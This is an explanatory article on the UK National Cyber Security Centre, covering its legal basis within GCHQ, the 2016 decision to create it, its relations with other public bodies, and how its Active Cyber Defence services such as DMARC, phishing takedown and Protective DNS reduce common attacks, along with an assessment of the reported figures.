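# The UK National Cyber Security Centre: A Public Technical Authority Inside an Intelligence Agency

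## What is the NCSC, and what is a technical authority?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British government's expert body on protecting computers, networks and the services that run on them. It opened in October 2016 as part of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the agency that intercepts communications for intelligence. Most of its original staff already worked in information security at GCHQ, and a smaller group came from MI5, the domestic security service. On its website, the NCSC says its mission is to make the UK "the safest place to live and work online". Its work includes password advice for families, warnings to banks and power companies about foreign hackers, and specialist help for organisations during serious attacks. It has no general power to give any of them orders.

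### GCHQ's two tasks

GCHQ collects signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting communications and electronic signals or by getting into computer systems. It also protects British information from foreign agencies and criminals who use the same methods. Both tasks draw on the same knowledge, because a mathematician who can see how a foreign cipher might be broken can also judge whether a British one is secure. In *Organising a Government for Cyber*, Hannigan (2019) traces the protective work from 1919, through the wartime codebreakers of Bletchley Park, to James Ellis and colleagues, whom he credits with creating public key cryptography in the 1960s. This technique lets two strangers set up a secret code over an open line.

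Robert Hannigan, who was director of GCHQ when the NCSC opened, knows the story well and has a stake in it. He still says bluntly that GCHQ's protective work had lower standing than its intelligence gathering. Until 2016 an arm of GCHQ called the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG) did the protective work, and many GCHQ staff saw a posting there as a step "backwards or downwards".

The legal basis for both tasks is section 3 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*. Subsection (1)(a) allows GCHQ to spy by monitoring, making use of or interfering with electromagnetic and other emissions, and the equipment that produces them, and to obtain information that way. Subsection (1)(b) gives GCHQ its protective function, which is "to provide advice and assistance" about languages and about "cryptography and other matters relating to the protection of information". That last phrase is the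 legal basis for nearly everything the NCSC does for the public.

Parliament has since widened the range of people whom GCHQ may advise. The 1994 wording covered the armed forces, government departments, and any other organisation determined in a manner specified by the Prime Minister, but not individuals. Section 251 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, replaced the last category, so GCHQ may now advise "other organisations or persons, or … the general public", in Britain or abroad, wherever it considers this appropriate. A dated copy of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* shows that section 3 had been amended by 13 February 2017, about four months after the centre began work. GCHQ had published a security guide for company boards in 2012, so the amendment probably did more to bring the law into line with existing practice than to begin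 a new one.

The Act also sets different limits on the two tasks. GCHQ may intercept only for national security, for the country's economic well-being in relation to people overseas, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. The advice function has no such list of purposes. Under section 5, a Secretary of State can issue GCHQ with a warrant that makes it lawful to enter or interfere with someone's property, but only for the work in subsection (1)(a), not for advice. The Act doesn't mention the NCSC, whose legal functions are those of GCHQ. Its first chief executive, Ciaran Martin, welcomed readers to "GCHQ's new National Cyber Security Centre" in *Making the UK the safest place to live and do business online*.

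### Authority without enforcement

A technical authority is the body whose expert judgement the state treats as definitive in a technical field, whether or not it can enforce that judgement. Before the NCSC existed, CESG held this title for "information assurance", the civil service's earlier term for much of what people now call cyber security. In *GCHQ the National Technical Authority for Information Assurance*, Ensor (2014), then a deputy director there, listed what the authority supplied: intelligence on attackers' capabilities, guidance on the risks, consultancy on applying the guidance, standards for products, services and people, and certificates for whatever met the standards. The list does not include issuing orders. Hannigan describes CESG as "a kind of consultant, with varying levels of impact", and adds that its reputation with its government customers was mixed.

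In a slide presentation, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the NCSC describes itself as the national technical authority and part of the government, "but not a policy department or a regulator". In the project the slides cover, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the policy department, wanted minimum security requirements for AI systems. It proposed a code of practice and put the draft out to consultation, with 12 workshops and 123 written responses, 80% of them in favour of its approach. The NCSC had already written guidelines on developing AI securely, and it joined DSIT and the data protection regulator in checking the technical content of a guide to the code. The code then went to ETSI, a European standards body, which developed it into a technical specification. The members of a standards body, many of them companies with products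 to sell, negotiate its text, whereas the NCSC can publish its own judgement without a vote.

A regulator can enforce its findings. The *Joint statement from Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre*, issued while a telecoms security bill was before Parliament, set out the two bodies' roles. The NCSC advises the Secretary of State on national security in telecoms. Ofcom regulates the telecoms companies and takes technical advice from the NCSC when it exercises its powers. The police differ from both because they pursue offenders, collecting evidence for use in court and making arrests. The NCSC also studies attackers, but it does so to remove them from networks and keep them out of others.

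The boundary with policy is the least clear. The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall* describes a blog post in which the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, and a colleague identified only as Paul W called for more political attention to cyber security after years of delay to new legislation. Technical advisers who publish under their own names can embarrass ministers into acting, but they cannot introduce the bill themselves.

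The centre's own work comes to roughly this:

- Guidance: written advice for households, sole traders, firms of every size, public bodies and security specialists.
- Threat assessment: judgements about who is attacking British targets, how, and what they may do next.
- Incident response: specialist help for the victims of serious attacks, and coordination of the other public bodies involved.
- Information sharing: warnings to companies, and a channel for companies to report what they see on their own networks.
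- Certification: schemes such as Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate for organisations, and lists of commercial suppliers that meet NCSC standards.
- Support for regulators: technical advice, and a common method for judging how well an essential service manages its cyber risk.
- Skills: teaching materials for schools, and work with universities and professional trainers.

The NCSC also runs automated services, called Active Cyber Defence, that block or remove common attacks in bulk. The menus of the NCSC's *Annual Review 2026* link to all of this, from passkeys for the general public to a programme for start-up companies.

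### The bodies around it

Several other public bodies have a part in cyber security, and most of them can do something that the NCSC cannot.

| Body | Its part in cyber security | What it can require of a company |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Advises, assesses threats, helps victims, certifies | Nothing in general |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Makes policy on the security of businesses, and prepares legislation | Whatever Parliament enacts |
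| Cabinet Office | Coordinates departments and national strategy | Nothing directly |
| National Crime Agency, with police forces | Investigates cyber crime and pursues offenders | Evidence, under criminal law |
| Sector regulators, such as Ofcom (telecoms) and Ofgem (energy) | Enforce security duties in their own industries | Information, improvements and fines |
| National Cyber Force | Conducts offensive operations against adversaries' systems | Nothing; companies are not its business |

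The second and third rows changed in the summer of 2026. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister that July, abolished DSIT and divided up its work. He moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the government, to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Cyber security policy went to the culture department (SC Media UK, *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*), which again became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, its name from 2017 to 2023. Its interim structure chart for September has one team for cyber security and digital identity and another called the Government Cyber Unit (DCMS, 2026). The government website still listed DSIT as the publisher of DCMS's September newsletter, which invited businesses to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge (DCMS, 2026).

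The NCSC stayed inside GCHQ. People in the industry disagreed about how the move would affect it. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Media UK that cyber security had gone to a department "where it doesn't feature in the name or the primary remit", and asked whether the NCSC and the AI Security Institute could keep working closely when their policy questions belonged to different departments. Jake Taylor of Filigran, a security company, saw some logic in putting cyber security next to telecoms and the government's digital services. Both had little evidence so soon after the change. The change does show that ministers can rearrange the policy departments without moving the experts when the technical authority sits outside them.

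### Command, staff and money

The chief executive of the NCSC reports to the Director of GCHQ, who reports to the Foreign Secretary. The chief executive is Richard Horne, who warned of a coming rise in attacks at the launch of the annual review in November 2026 (Alexander Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The Foreign Secretary is Ed Miliband (Civil Service World, *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet*, 2026). Under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, the Director is appointed by "the Secretary of State". The Act does not specify which one, but in practice it is the Foreign Secretary. The Director must report every year to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State, and must ensure that GCHQ does nothing to further the interests of a political party.

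The ministers who make cyber policy are outside this chain. According to Hannigan, the minister who led on the national strategy and the NCSC in 2019 sat in the Cabinet Office, while the chief executive reported through GCHQ to the Foreign Office. Hannigan calls the arrangement "still a work in progress", partly because Parliament has to examine the secret part of the work through its Intelligence and Security Committee. The July 2026 reorganisation put the policy lead for business security in a third department but did not change the chain of command.

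The government publishes no separate budget for the NCSC. GCHQ draws its money from the Single Intelligence Account, a common fund for GCHQ, MI5 and the foreign intelligence service MI6. The national cyber security strategy had £1.9 billion to spend across government over the five years from 2016 to 2021, but some reference works give this as the NCSC's annual budget. An older figure gives a better idea of scale. According to Hannigan, GCHQ received nearly 60% of the £650 million cyber security programme that ministers launched in 2010. The usual figure for the centre's staff is more than 1,000, with no breakdown by role. In its *Annual Review 2020* (2020), the NCSC said that, as part of a national security organisation, it could not disclose all its work.

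### A water company under attack

A hypothetical company supplies drinking water to a million people in England. One Sunday night, criminals log in with a contractor's stolen password. They copy the customer records, encrypt the billing system and reach a computer that engineers use to monitor a treatment works.

The company has to act first because it owns the network. Its managers decide whether to disconnect the treatment works and run it by hand, and they will probably hire a commercial response firm, perhaps one from the NCSC's list. They also report the attack through the NCSC's website. Staff there judge how serious it is, and a threat to a million people's water ranks high. NCSC specialists tell the company how this group usually moves through a network and what to check next. Some of that knowledge may come from GCHQ's interception, which no commercial firm could offer. The specialists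 also warn other water companies that use the same contractor.

Telling the NCSC does not fulfil the company's legal duties. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which set security and reporting duties for essential services, it must also notify the authority for its sector. For drinking water in England, that authority is the environment secretary, on whose behalf the Drinking Water Inspectorate does the work. The Information Commission, the data protection regulator until recently called the Information Commissioner's Office, deals with the stolen customer records.

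The National Crime Agency, meanwhile, opens an investigation. Its officers want the attackers' messages and payment details preserved, and they work with foreign police if the suspects are abroad. The environment department plans for a loss of supply, and the Cabinet Office brings ministers together if taps may run dry. The culture department has no operational role, though its officials may want to use the case to argue for tighter law. If the analysts conclude that a foreign state was behind the attack, ministers decide whether to say so publicly and whether the National Cyber Force should respond.

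A month later the NCSC advises the company to separate its office network from its treatment works. The work is expensive, and the board says no. The NCSC can explain the danger again, but it can't order the company to do the work. The Drinking Water Inspectorate can inspect the company and, if it finds a breach of the regulations, order the board to fix it.

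## Why was the NCSC put inside GCHQ in 2016?

In early 2015 a water company under cyber attack would have had to work out which government body to call. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), part of MI5, advised essential industries on security. CERT-UK, a team in the Cabinet Office, coordinated the response to incidents. CESG, part of GCHQ, knew most about the technology but dealt mainly with government customers. That year ministers, led on this subject by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, George Osborne, decided to create a single centre under the director of GCHQ, although many departments would have preferred a looser arrangement.

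The fullest account of the decision comes from Hannigan, then director of GCHQ. The other main source is Martin, who headed GCHQ's cyber security side before he ran the NCSC. Both men helped bring about the outcome and gained from it, so the findings of auditors and parliamentary committees deserve extra weight where they address the same points.

### Too many bodies

Gordon Brown, then Prime Minister, commissioned the first study of the problem in 2007. Hannigan recalls that some 15 departments, agencies and police bodies thought they had a key role, and nobody was sure which would handle a given incident. Few of the people giving advice had deep technical skills, and only CESG and a small team in CPNI recruited and kept real experts. The strategy that followed in 2009 called for coherence and central control but also created two more bodies: an Office for Cyber Security in the Cabinet Office,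 to make policy, and a Cyber Security Operations Centre at GCHQ, to watch for new threats and improve the technical response to incidents.

The £650 million programme of 2010 had grown to £860 million by 2015 (Osborne, 2015, *Chancellor's speech to GCHQ on cyber security*), probably because ministers had added money. The Centre for Cyber Assessment started work inside GCHQ in 2013, with staff from across government. It assessed how serious cyber threats were, because ministers had a framework for judging terrorist plots but none for cyber attacks. CERT-UK, a computer emergency response team, followed in 2014 as the national focal point for incidents. Each new organisation filled a real gap, but also made it less clear to officials and companies whom they should ask for help.

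The best outside evidence of this confusion is *Protecting information across government* (2016), a report by the National Audit Office (NAO), Parliament's spending auditor. In April 2016 the NAO counted at least 12 teams or organisations in the centre of government with a role in protecting information. Its count is lower than Hannigan's partly because it leaves out the police and most departments. None of the departments the NAO interviewed understood who did what. CESG and CPNI both issued guidance, which officials often mistook for orders, and when two pieces of advice conflicted it was unclear who should decide between them. The board most clearly identified with information security had not met for almost two years.

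The auditors were studying how government looks after its own information, though, so their interviews contain little about companies. The evidence about companies is more anecdotal. Hannigan describes a visit to GCHQ's London office by Mark Carney, the new governor of the Bank of England, who complained that industry was getting advice from too many parts of government. Carney was making cyber resilience part of how the Bank regulated finance, and he took the same complaint to Osborne, who already wanted fewer bodies.

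In October 2015, hackers stole customer data from the telecoms company TalkTalk. Martin told Buller, in *NCSC founder Ciaran Martin*, that this was the first time a cyber incident had led the national news while the government was absent, without "any agency or authority" in the matter. (He misdates the breach to 2014.) The discussion was already well under way by then, but the breach came less than a month before Osborne announced the new centre.

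### The limits of persuasion

Hannigan thought that organising the advisers better would not have been enough, because advice was no longer achieving much. He says every survey of readiness, though he names none, showed that urging companies and individuals to do better had brought a significant improvement that then levelled off.

Paddy McGuinness, then deputy national security adviser, told the Public Accounts Committee in November 2016 that officials had analysed the malicious software passing probes on government and commercial networks in 2015 (*Protecting Information across Government*, hearing transcript, 2016). He said between 75% and 80% of it would have failed against anyone who installed updates and took basic care, such as not clicking on a link about a parcel. Government had been telling people to do these things for years. McGuinness and his colleagues concluded that they had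 to suppress such attacks in the network, before they reached the user.

Martin put the point more bluntly after leaving office, saying in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *One-off session with former chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre* (2021) that cyber security policy in the first 15 years of the century had been "very passive". He said governments had assumed that the market would deal with everything except the most advanced threats. He cited four American strategies, two under George W. Bush and two under Barack Obama, that had relied on encouraging companies to share information and had not really worked.

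A small office with a good website can give advice, but to block attacks across a whole country, a government needs engineers and a working relationship with the telecoms companies. The plateau was therefore a reason to build something stronger than CERT-UK, though it did not settle who should own the new body.

### A shared building or a single command

Officials considered putting staff from CERT-UK, CPNI, CESG and the other relevant bodies in one place under a coordinator, as Australia did at the time. Many departments liked this option because each organisation would have kept control of its own people. According to Hannigan, ministers rejected it because, although it might have improved coordination, it fell well short of what they had said they wanted.

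He gives the option only a few lines, but McGuinness's evidence to the Public Accounts Committee suggests that ministers had a point. Whitehall had already tried a mild form of co-location. CERT-UK had CESG people on its office floor, and two of the Cabinet Office's security units sat next to each other. These were among the 12 bodies whose roles the departments could not tell apart. The head of the National Audit Office pressed McGuinness on what had proved harder than expected since 2011. McGuinness said the interface between the bodies "was not good enough", and that the government had combined them for that reason. A coordinator with real authority, which Britain never tried, might have done better than co-location.

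Ministers could also have set up a new civil service agency and moved CESG into it. Hannigan mentions this possibility only in passing, saying that foreign allies would have found such a body hard to deal with. He describes a debate in a ministerial committee but no formal comparison of costs and benefits, so it is difficult to know how seriously anyone examined the idea.

### The arguments for GCHQ

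Hannigan writes that putting the NCSC inside GCHQ was "obvious" to ministers, mainly because the experts were already there. David Cameron, the Prime Minister, had noticed that when many departments met to discuss an incident, most of the questions went to GCHQ. Osborne called the agency "a centre of capability that we cannot duplicate". The National Audit Office, which had no stake in GCHQ's standing, also found that few departments had the skills to manage their information risks alone. With so few specialists available, a second centre would have had to recruit them from GCHQ.

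This is strictly an argument for using CESG's staff, who could in principle have left GCHQ together. How much they would have lost by leaving depends on the work they did. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Cyber Security* (2018), Martin divided the NCSC's staff into three groups of about 250. One was the operational core from GCHQ, often with experience of signals intelligence. Another studied technology and how to protect it, and the third consisted of advisers, communications specialists and other outward-facing staff. On those figures, only about a third of the staff did work close to GCHQ's main work. The rest could probably have done their jobs elsewhere, though the researchers would have had fewer expert colleagues to consult.

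GCHQ also had secret data. For some years officials had assumed that open bodies such as CERT-UK could deal with most incidents and call in GCHQ for the most sophisticated attacks by foreign states. In practice, Hannigan says, GCHQ itself was detecting a rising number of high-grade attacks and then defending against them. Osborne told GCHQ staff that they had handled 200 national security incidents a month in the summer of 2015, twice the rate of a year before, and were monitoring threats from advanced attackers against 450 companies. GCHQ supplied those numbers and Osborne did not define an incident, so part of the rise may be due to better detection.

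McGuinness's figure on malicious software, however, suggests that secret data was often unnecessary, since organisations can install updates without intercepted messages. Secret data helped most against a small number of very capable attackers, though that help could still be valuable. Martin told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in 2021 that being part of GCHQ let the NCSC spot when hostile states moved from one kind of target to another, for instance from energy companies to universities. During the pandemic, small institutions doing vaccine research had suddenly become targets, and few of them could have anticipated an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

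The argument about allies is the hardest to check. Hannigan writes that full ownership by GCHQ reassured foreign intelligence services that their data would be safe, but he names no country, and the exchanges are secret. Martin did care about the American audience. He presented the new centre in Washington in September 2016, before it had opened in London, and CyberWire's *GCHQ's new National Cyber Security Center* (2016) reports that he praised more than seven decades of partnership with the National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart. The claim is plausible for intelligence about foreign states but has little bearing on password advice.

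Cost also favoured GCHQ, although Hannigan does not emphasise it. In 2018 Martin told peers and MPs that the centre's total funding was £158 million in 2016–17 and due to reach £285 million by 2021. The money came from GCHQ's core funding, the national cyber security programme and other sources, including the Ministry of Defence. These figures excluded the cost of GCHQ capabilities that serve both intelligence and security. An independent centre would have had to borrow those capabilities, pay for its own, or do without them.

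### The objections, and MI5's answer to one of them

Departments did not want to hand their staff and responsibilities to what Hannigan calls "a part of the secret world and its unusual culture". He credits Andrew Parker, the director general of MI5, with changing their minds. Parker agreed to put CPNI's cyber staff into the NCSC, under the new centre's control. CPNI had the only other serious group of experts in government, and MI5 was GCHQ's equal, with its own reasons to protect its territory. Once Parker had given up his specialists, departments with few or none could not easily insist on keeping their responsibilities. MI5 kept the rest of CPNI, which advised on physical security and the risk from insiders.

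Accountability was still a concern in 2018, when Lord Hamilton complained at a session of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that responsibility for cyber security was so spread out "that nobody is responsible for anything". David Lidington, the minister who answered for the strategy, rejected this and pointed to the National Security Council, the committee of ministers chaired by the Prime Minister. Martin welcomed the arrangement, which he thought gave him ministerial support and enough freedom to do the work. The arrangement might be less welcome to a committee trying to find out who had made a decision.

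Some people in politics also feared that Edward Snowden's disclosures would make companies unwilling to work with a centre inside GCHQ. Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, had given journalists documents in 2013 about mass interception by that agency and GCHQ. Hannigan replies that industry was "universally in favour" of a solution built on deep expertise and that the public had always supported GCHQ.

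Baroness Lane-Fox, a director of Twitter, told Martin at the committee's 2018 session that nearly every witness had praised the NCSC, but that some had described early tensions with industry over where the boundaries lay. SecurityWeek picked out a "cryptic comment" in the report by the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, *Cyber Security of the UK's Critical National Infrastructure*, about "unresolved tensions derived from its status as part of GCHQ". CyberWire reported that Martin had already accepted in Washington that the centre's public role was in tension with its connection to intelligence, but had defended its place as "deliberately and fully a part of GCHQ". Despite these tensions, Martin told the committee in 2018 that he had never had cause to report a general refusal to cooperate by critically important companies.

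Hannigan thought the greater difficulty was with his own staff. GCHQ was even less public than MI5 or MI6, and staff who start to appear in public under their own names may find some later jobs closed to them. Even CESG was unsure it wanted responsibility for the whole country. Because both sides had strong reasons to separate, the settlement tied them closely together. Every member of the NCSC's staff belonged to GCHQ, and the NCSC's chief executive sat on GCHQ's board. Martin was a career civil servant, and Hannigan says this background reassured people on all sides. The NCSC had its headquarters in London, away from GCHQ's main site in Cheltenham, to make it easier for companies to approach.

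### Why the police stayed outside

The National Crime Agency kept the lead on cyber crime and worked closely with the NCSC from outside its chain of command. There was a strong case for including detectives in the centre, because almost every cyber attack is also a crime. But British police forces and prosecutors are independent, and ministers cannot direct them in a particular case. Hannigan called putting officers under an intelligence official "impossible and inappropriate".

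The arrangement was facing an early test when McGuinness described it to the Public Accounts Committee, because criminals had just attacked Tesco Bank. He said the case went straight to the National Crime Agency, whose staff worked alongside the NCSC's. Looking back in 2021, Martin thought the handover between the two worked well. Intelligence officials led when a state was behind an attack, and the police could lead when the suspects were criminals within reach of Western law, though many of the worst criminals were not.

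Ministers also kept skills policy out of the centre, giving it to the culture department. Hannigan and his colleagues resisted suggestions that the NCSC should become a regulator.

### What moved, and when

| Body | Home before 2016 | Its work | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESG, with its incident team GovCertUK | GCHQ | Advised government, set standards, handled incidents on government networks | Joined the NCSC as its largest part |
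| Centre for Cyber Assessment | GCHQ | Judged the seriousness of threats | Joined the NCSC |
| CERT-UK | Cabinet Office | Coordinated incident response, ran an information-sharing scheme for companies | Joined the NCSC and closed |
| CPNI's cyber team | MI5 | Advised critical national infrastructure | Joined the NCSC; the rest of CPNI stayed in MI5 |
| Three security policy units | Cabinet Office | Wrote policy and standards for departments | Merged into one Cabinet Office directorate |

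From GCHQ's perspective, creating the NCSC meant reorganising its own security staff and taking over one team from the Cabinet Office and another from MI5. The NCSC is usually described as a merger of four bodies, but two of them, GovCertUK and CESG, already belonged to GCHQ, and McGuinness told MPs that they were "basically the same thing".

Osborne announced the plan at GCHQ on 17 November 2015. He promised to deal with the "alphabet soup" of agencies by creating a "National Cyber Centre" that would report to the director of GCHQ. He also set aside £1.9 billion for the national strategy, which included the centre. On 24 March 2016 Hancock (2016), then Minister for the Cabinet Office, told Parliament that the centre would open in October as part of GCHQ.

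In May ministers published HM Government's *Prospectus Introducing the National Cyber Security Centre* (2016) and asked industry for its views on the design. The foreword already had Martin "reporting into GCHQ", so companies could influence what the centre did but not which organisation it belonged to. On 10 October Gummer (2016), Hancock's successor, reported that CERT-UK had ceased operating and that its staff and functions had moved to the NCSC. The NCSC began work that month in what Hannigan calls shadow form, and the Queen opened its headquarters on 14 February 2017. In 2019 Hannigan put its staff at around 740.

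MPs thought the government had taken too long to set up a national centre. It had named cyber attack as one of the country's top threats in 2010, and Meg Hillier, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, asked McGuinness why it was only now setting one up. He replied that the bodies created since then had been stages in a longer process and that the new design drew on what officials had learned from them. That is partly fair, as CERT-UK and the Centre for Cyber Assessment both became working parts of the NCSC. But the 2009 strategy had already called for central control. Hillier welcomed the NCSC but said ministers had been too slow to consolidate. Her committee also wanted more detail about the centre's work soon, according to Civil Service World's *Whitehall's cyber security efforts must be better coordinated, say MPs*. The National Audit Office reserved judgement on whether the NCSC had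 the capacity to serve both government and the private sector.

### Martin's regret

Some years after leaving, Martin told a security conference that he wished he had appreciated the criminal threat sooner. Because the NCSC descended from GCHQ, he said, according to IT Pro's *NCSC founder details 'biggest regret' in underestimating organised cyber crime*, it had an incentive to concentrate on the big threats from states. Meanwhile, "we underestimated the potency of systematic organised crime", which was often based in countries such as Russia but not directly controlled by their governments.

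The founders did consider crime. Osborne praised GCHQ for helping the police against Dridex, Shylock and GameOver Zeus, three malicious programs that criminals used to steal money, and Martin complained in Washington that too many simple criminal attacks were succeeding. Their mistake seems to have been underestimating how capable criminals could become. In 2016 they saw states as the sophisticated attackers and most criminals as crude. In June 2018 Martin told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the best criminal groups operated "at almost nation-state level". By 2021 his chief worry was ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.

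GCHQ's specialists brought the priorities of an intelligence agency with them, and the police's separate lead on cyber crime probably reinforced those priorities. In the prospectus, HM Government directed victims of cyber crime to Action Fraud, the national reporting service, and ruled out a public enquiry line at the NCSC. McGuinness told MPs that a business hit by ransomware would want the National Cyber Crime Unit, part of the National Crime Agency. An NCSC official faced with both a suspected Russian intelligence operation and a locked payroll system therefore had good reason to think the payroll case belonged to another body.

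A centre built around CERT-UK and its business contacts might have noticed the change earlier, but it would have been less able to find out who the gangs were and how they worked. Ransomware also grew quickly in countries with quite different arrangements. Martin's explanation is one man's hindsight, but it is better evidence than most of what the founders have said about their design, because it counts against a decision he had defended in public.

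## How does it improve security without power to compel?

By the time the NCSC opened, urging people to be careful online was no longer bringing much improvement. The NCSC still gave advice, but it tried to ask for things people could do, and it published its reasons. Its Active Cyber Defence services stop common attacks before anyone has to make a good decision. For example, employees don't need training to spot fraudulent emails that are blocked before reaching them.

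### Advice for boards, and advice to stop

GCHQ's first big attempt at public guidance was "10 Steps to Cyber Security", which it issued in 2012 with the business department, the Cabinet Office and MI5's infrastructure advisers. Hannigan calls it successful and practical. It was written for company directors, and its steps included deciding who is responsible for the risk, controlling memory sticks and planning for an incident. A director could ask whether somebody had configured the firewall without knowing how to do it. The NCSC rewrote the list in 2021, adding supply chains and keeping track of the equipment a company owns.

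Hannigan gives no figures for the guide's success. In the government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey of 2024, only about one business in eight had heard of it. That is partly to be expected, since most businesses are tiny and the guide was written for boards, but it does show that publishing a good document isn't enough to make it widely known.

The advice on passwords had a clearer effect. For years, most large organisations made staff change their passwords every month or every quarter. In 2015 CESG advised them to stop, and in 2016 it published an explanation. A forced change helps only if a thief has the password, the owner doesn't know, and the thief waits until after the change to use it. Most thieves use a stolen password at once. The rule also burdens everybody, because people forget the new password, write it down, or alter the old one by a digit.

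Research already supported the last point. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied the successive passwords of more than 7,700 old university accounts. For 41% of the accounts, they could work out a later password from an earlier one within seconds.

The American standards institute NIST also dropped its support for routine password changes in 2017, and Microsoft removed the rule from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. Both could read the same research, so CESG can't claim all the credit. Publishing the argument still mattered, because a security manager could show it to an auditor who insisted on the old rule. CESG's advice was also much easier to take than advice to rebuild a network, because it gave organisations less to do and saved them money and annoyance.

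Critics often say the centre's guidance is too general to act on. Much of it describes the outcomes an organisation should reach and leaves the method open. A bank's security team can turn "control who has access to what" into settings on particular machines, but the owner of a garage with six employees probably can't. The argument for this approach is that precise instructions go out of date and tempt people to tick boxes. The password rule, for example, was specific and easy to audit, but it was wrong. The NCSC has compromised by writing differently for different readers. Its 2017 guide for small businesses lists particular things to switch on and back up, and Cyber Essentials sets fixed technical controls, while the Cyber Assessment Framework for essential services keeps to outcomes.

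A company that understands the advice may still have no commercial reason to follow it, and clearer writing would not change that. Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that the incentives to do so were too weak. According to Alexander Martin of The Record, the annual review for 2026 found that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had a patch.

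### A fake tax refund, step by step

Hannigan traces Active Cyber Defence to experiments with British telecoms companies under the cyber security programme of 2010. Ian Levy, the NCSC's first technical director, turned the idea into a set of services that scan, filter and send removal requests. The name can be confusing because Americans often use "active defence" to mean hacking back at an attacker.

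In 2016 somebody was sending 58,000 malicious emails a day from taxrefund@gov.uk, according to a speech Ciaran Martin gave in Washington that September. Suppose each email promised a refund and linked to a copy of the tax office's website that asked for card details.

The criminal first needs somewhere to host the copy, such as a small council's neglected website. Web Check scanned public sector websites for known weaknesses, such as outdated software or an expired security certificate, and sent the owner plain-language instructions for fixing them. If the council acted, the criminal had to find another site. Web Check couldn't install the update itself, so it too only gave advice, but the advice concerned a specific fault and went to the person responsible for it.

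Next the criminal sends the emails. The original design of email lets a sender put any address in the "from" line. Under a standard called DMARC, the receiving email provider checks whether the message came from a server on the domain owner's published list, and whether it carries the domain's digital signature. If neither check succeeds for the domain that the reader sees, the provider looks up the owner's published instruction to deliver the message anyway, treat it as spam, or reject it. Once the owner of gov.uk has chosen to reject such messages, a provider that follows DMARC won't deliver anything from taxrefund@gov.uk. Martin told his audience that whoever had been sending the emails had stopped.

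An organisation that starts by rejecting all email that fails the checks may lose real messages, such as those from a newsletter company it forgot to list as an approved sender. Email providers therefore send reports to the domain owner, and the NCSC built the Mail Check service to collect and explain them.

The criminal can get around DMARC by registering a new domain with "hmrc" and "refund" in its name and setting up DMARC correctly for it. The email then passes every check and arrives, so the next defence is takedown. Netcraft, a security company working for the NCSC, looks for fraudulent sites in spam and in suspicious emails, which the public has been able to forward to a government address since 2020. It sends the evidence to the company hosting the site and asks it to remove the site. Most hosting companies agree to the request because fraud breaks their own terms, but a host that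 ignores its mail or makes money from criminals may leave the site up for much longer.

Until the site is taken down, a hospital clerk may click on the link. Her computer then looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Public bodies that have joined Protective DNS send these lookups to a service that checks them against a list of malicious domains. If the refund site is on the list, the service returns no address and the browser can't connect. The service can also block malicious software already on the hospital's computers from reaching its controller, and security staff can use the record of the attempt to help find the software. Protective DNS doesn't protect the clerk if she opens the email at home on her own phone.

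### What the figures can bear

Levy published the first results in *Active Cyber Defence: One Year On* (2018), and a second report followed in 2019. Both include some baselines, which is rare in this field.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median life of a phishing site hosted in Britain | 26 hours, before the service | 3 hours, 2017 |
| Median life of a site imitating British government, hosted anywhere | 42 hours, before the service | 10 hours, 2017 |
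| Britain's share of the phishing sites Netcraft could see worldwide | 5.3%, June 2016 | 3.1%, November 2017 |
| Phishing campaigns imitating the tax office | 2,466 in 2017 | 1,332 in 2018 |

The first two rows are the most convincing, because takedown directly affects how long a site survives. But cutting a site's life by nearly nine-tenths probably prevents a smaller share of the losses, because many people who fall for an email do so soon after it arrives.

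The third row is weaker evidence than it appears. Phishing grew quickly worldwide over the same period, so the number of phishing sites in Britain fell by much less than Britain's share. A British taxpayer is also no safer if the fake page moves to a server in another country. Hannigan acknowledges that some of this displacement was intended. The goal of making Britain the safest place to do business online rested on the assumption that stronger defences would push crime towards easier targets abroad. He says this assumption would stay untested for some time because good measurements are hard to collect.

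The drop in tax-office campaigns fits what DMARC and takedown should do. The tax office was the 16th most imitated brand in the world in 2016 and soon left the top hundred. But the tax office had itself worked hard on the problem, and criminals could switch to text messages or imitate a bank instead, and the figures can't separate these effects.

Later totals are bigger and harder to interpret. The NCSC reported removing about 700,000 scam campaigns in 2020 and 2.7 million in 2021, after extending the service to scams such as fake investment schemes with celebrity endorsements. More removals can mean better defence, more crime or a wider definition. Protective DNS figures are also hard to interpret. In 2020 the service handled roughly 237 billion lookups and blocked about 105 million, but one infected computer can repeat the same lookup thousands of times.

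The NCSC could have run a fairer test by comparing infections among public bodies that joined Protective DNS early with those among bodies still waiting to join. The early annual reports contain no such comparison. The main outside study, *UK Active Cyber Defence* (2019) by Tim Stevens, Kevin O'Brien, Richard Overill and colleagues at King's College London, concludes that the programme had worked well in the public sector and argues for extending it to private firms as a public good. However, the study is a policy assessment that relies on the NCSC's numbers for the programme's effects, so it is useful support for the design but shouldn't count as a second measurement.

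### Starting with government, then handing services over

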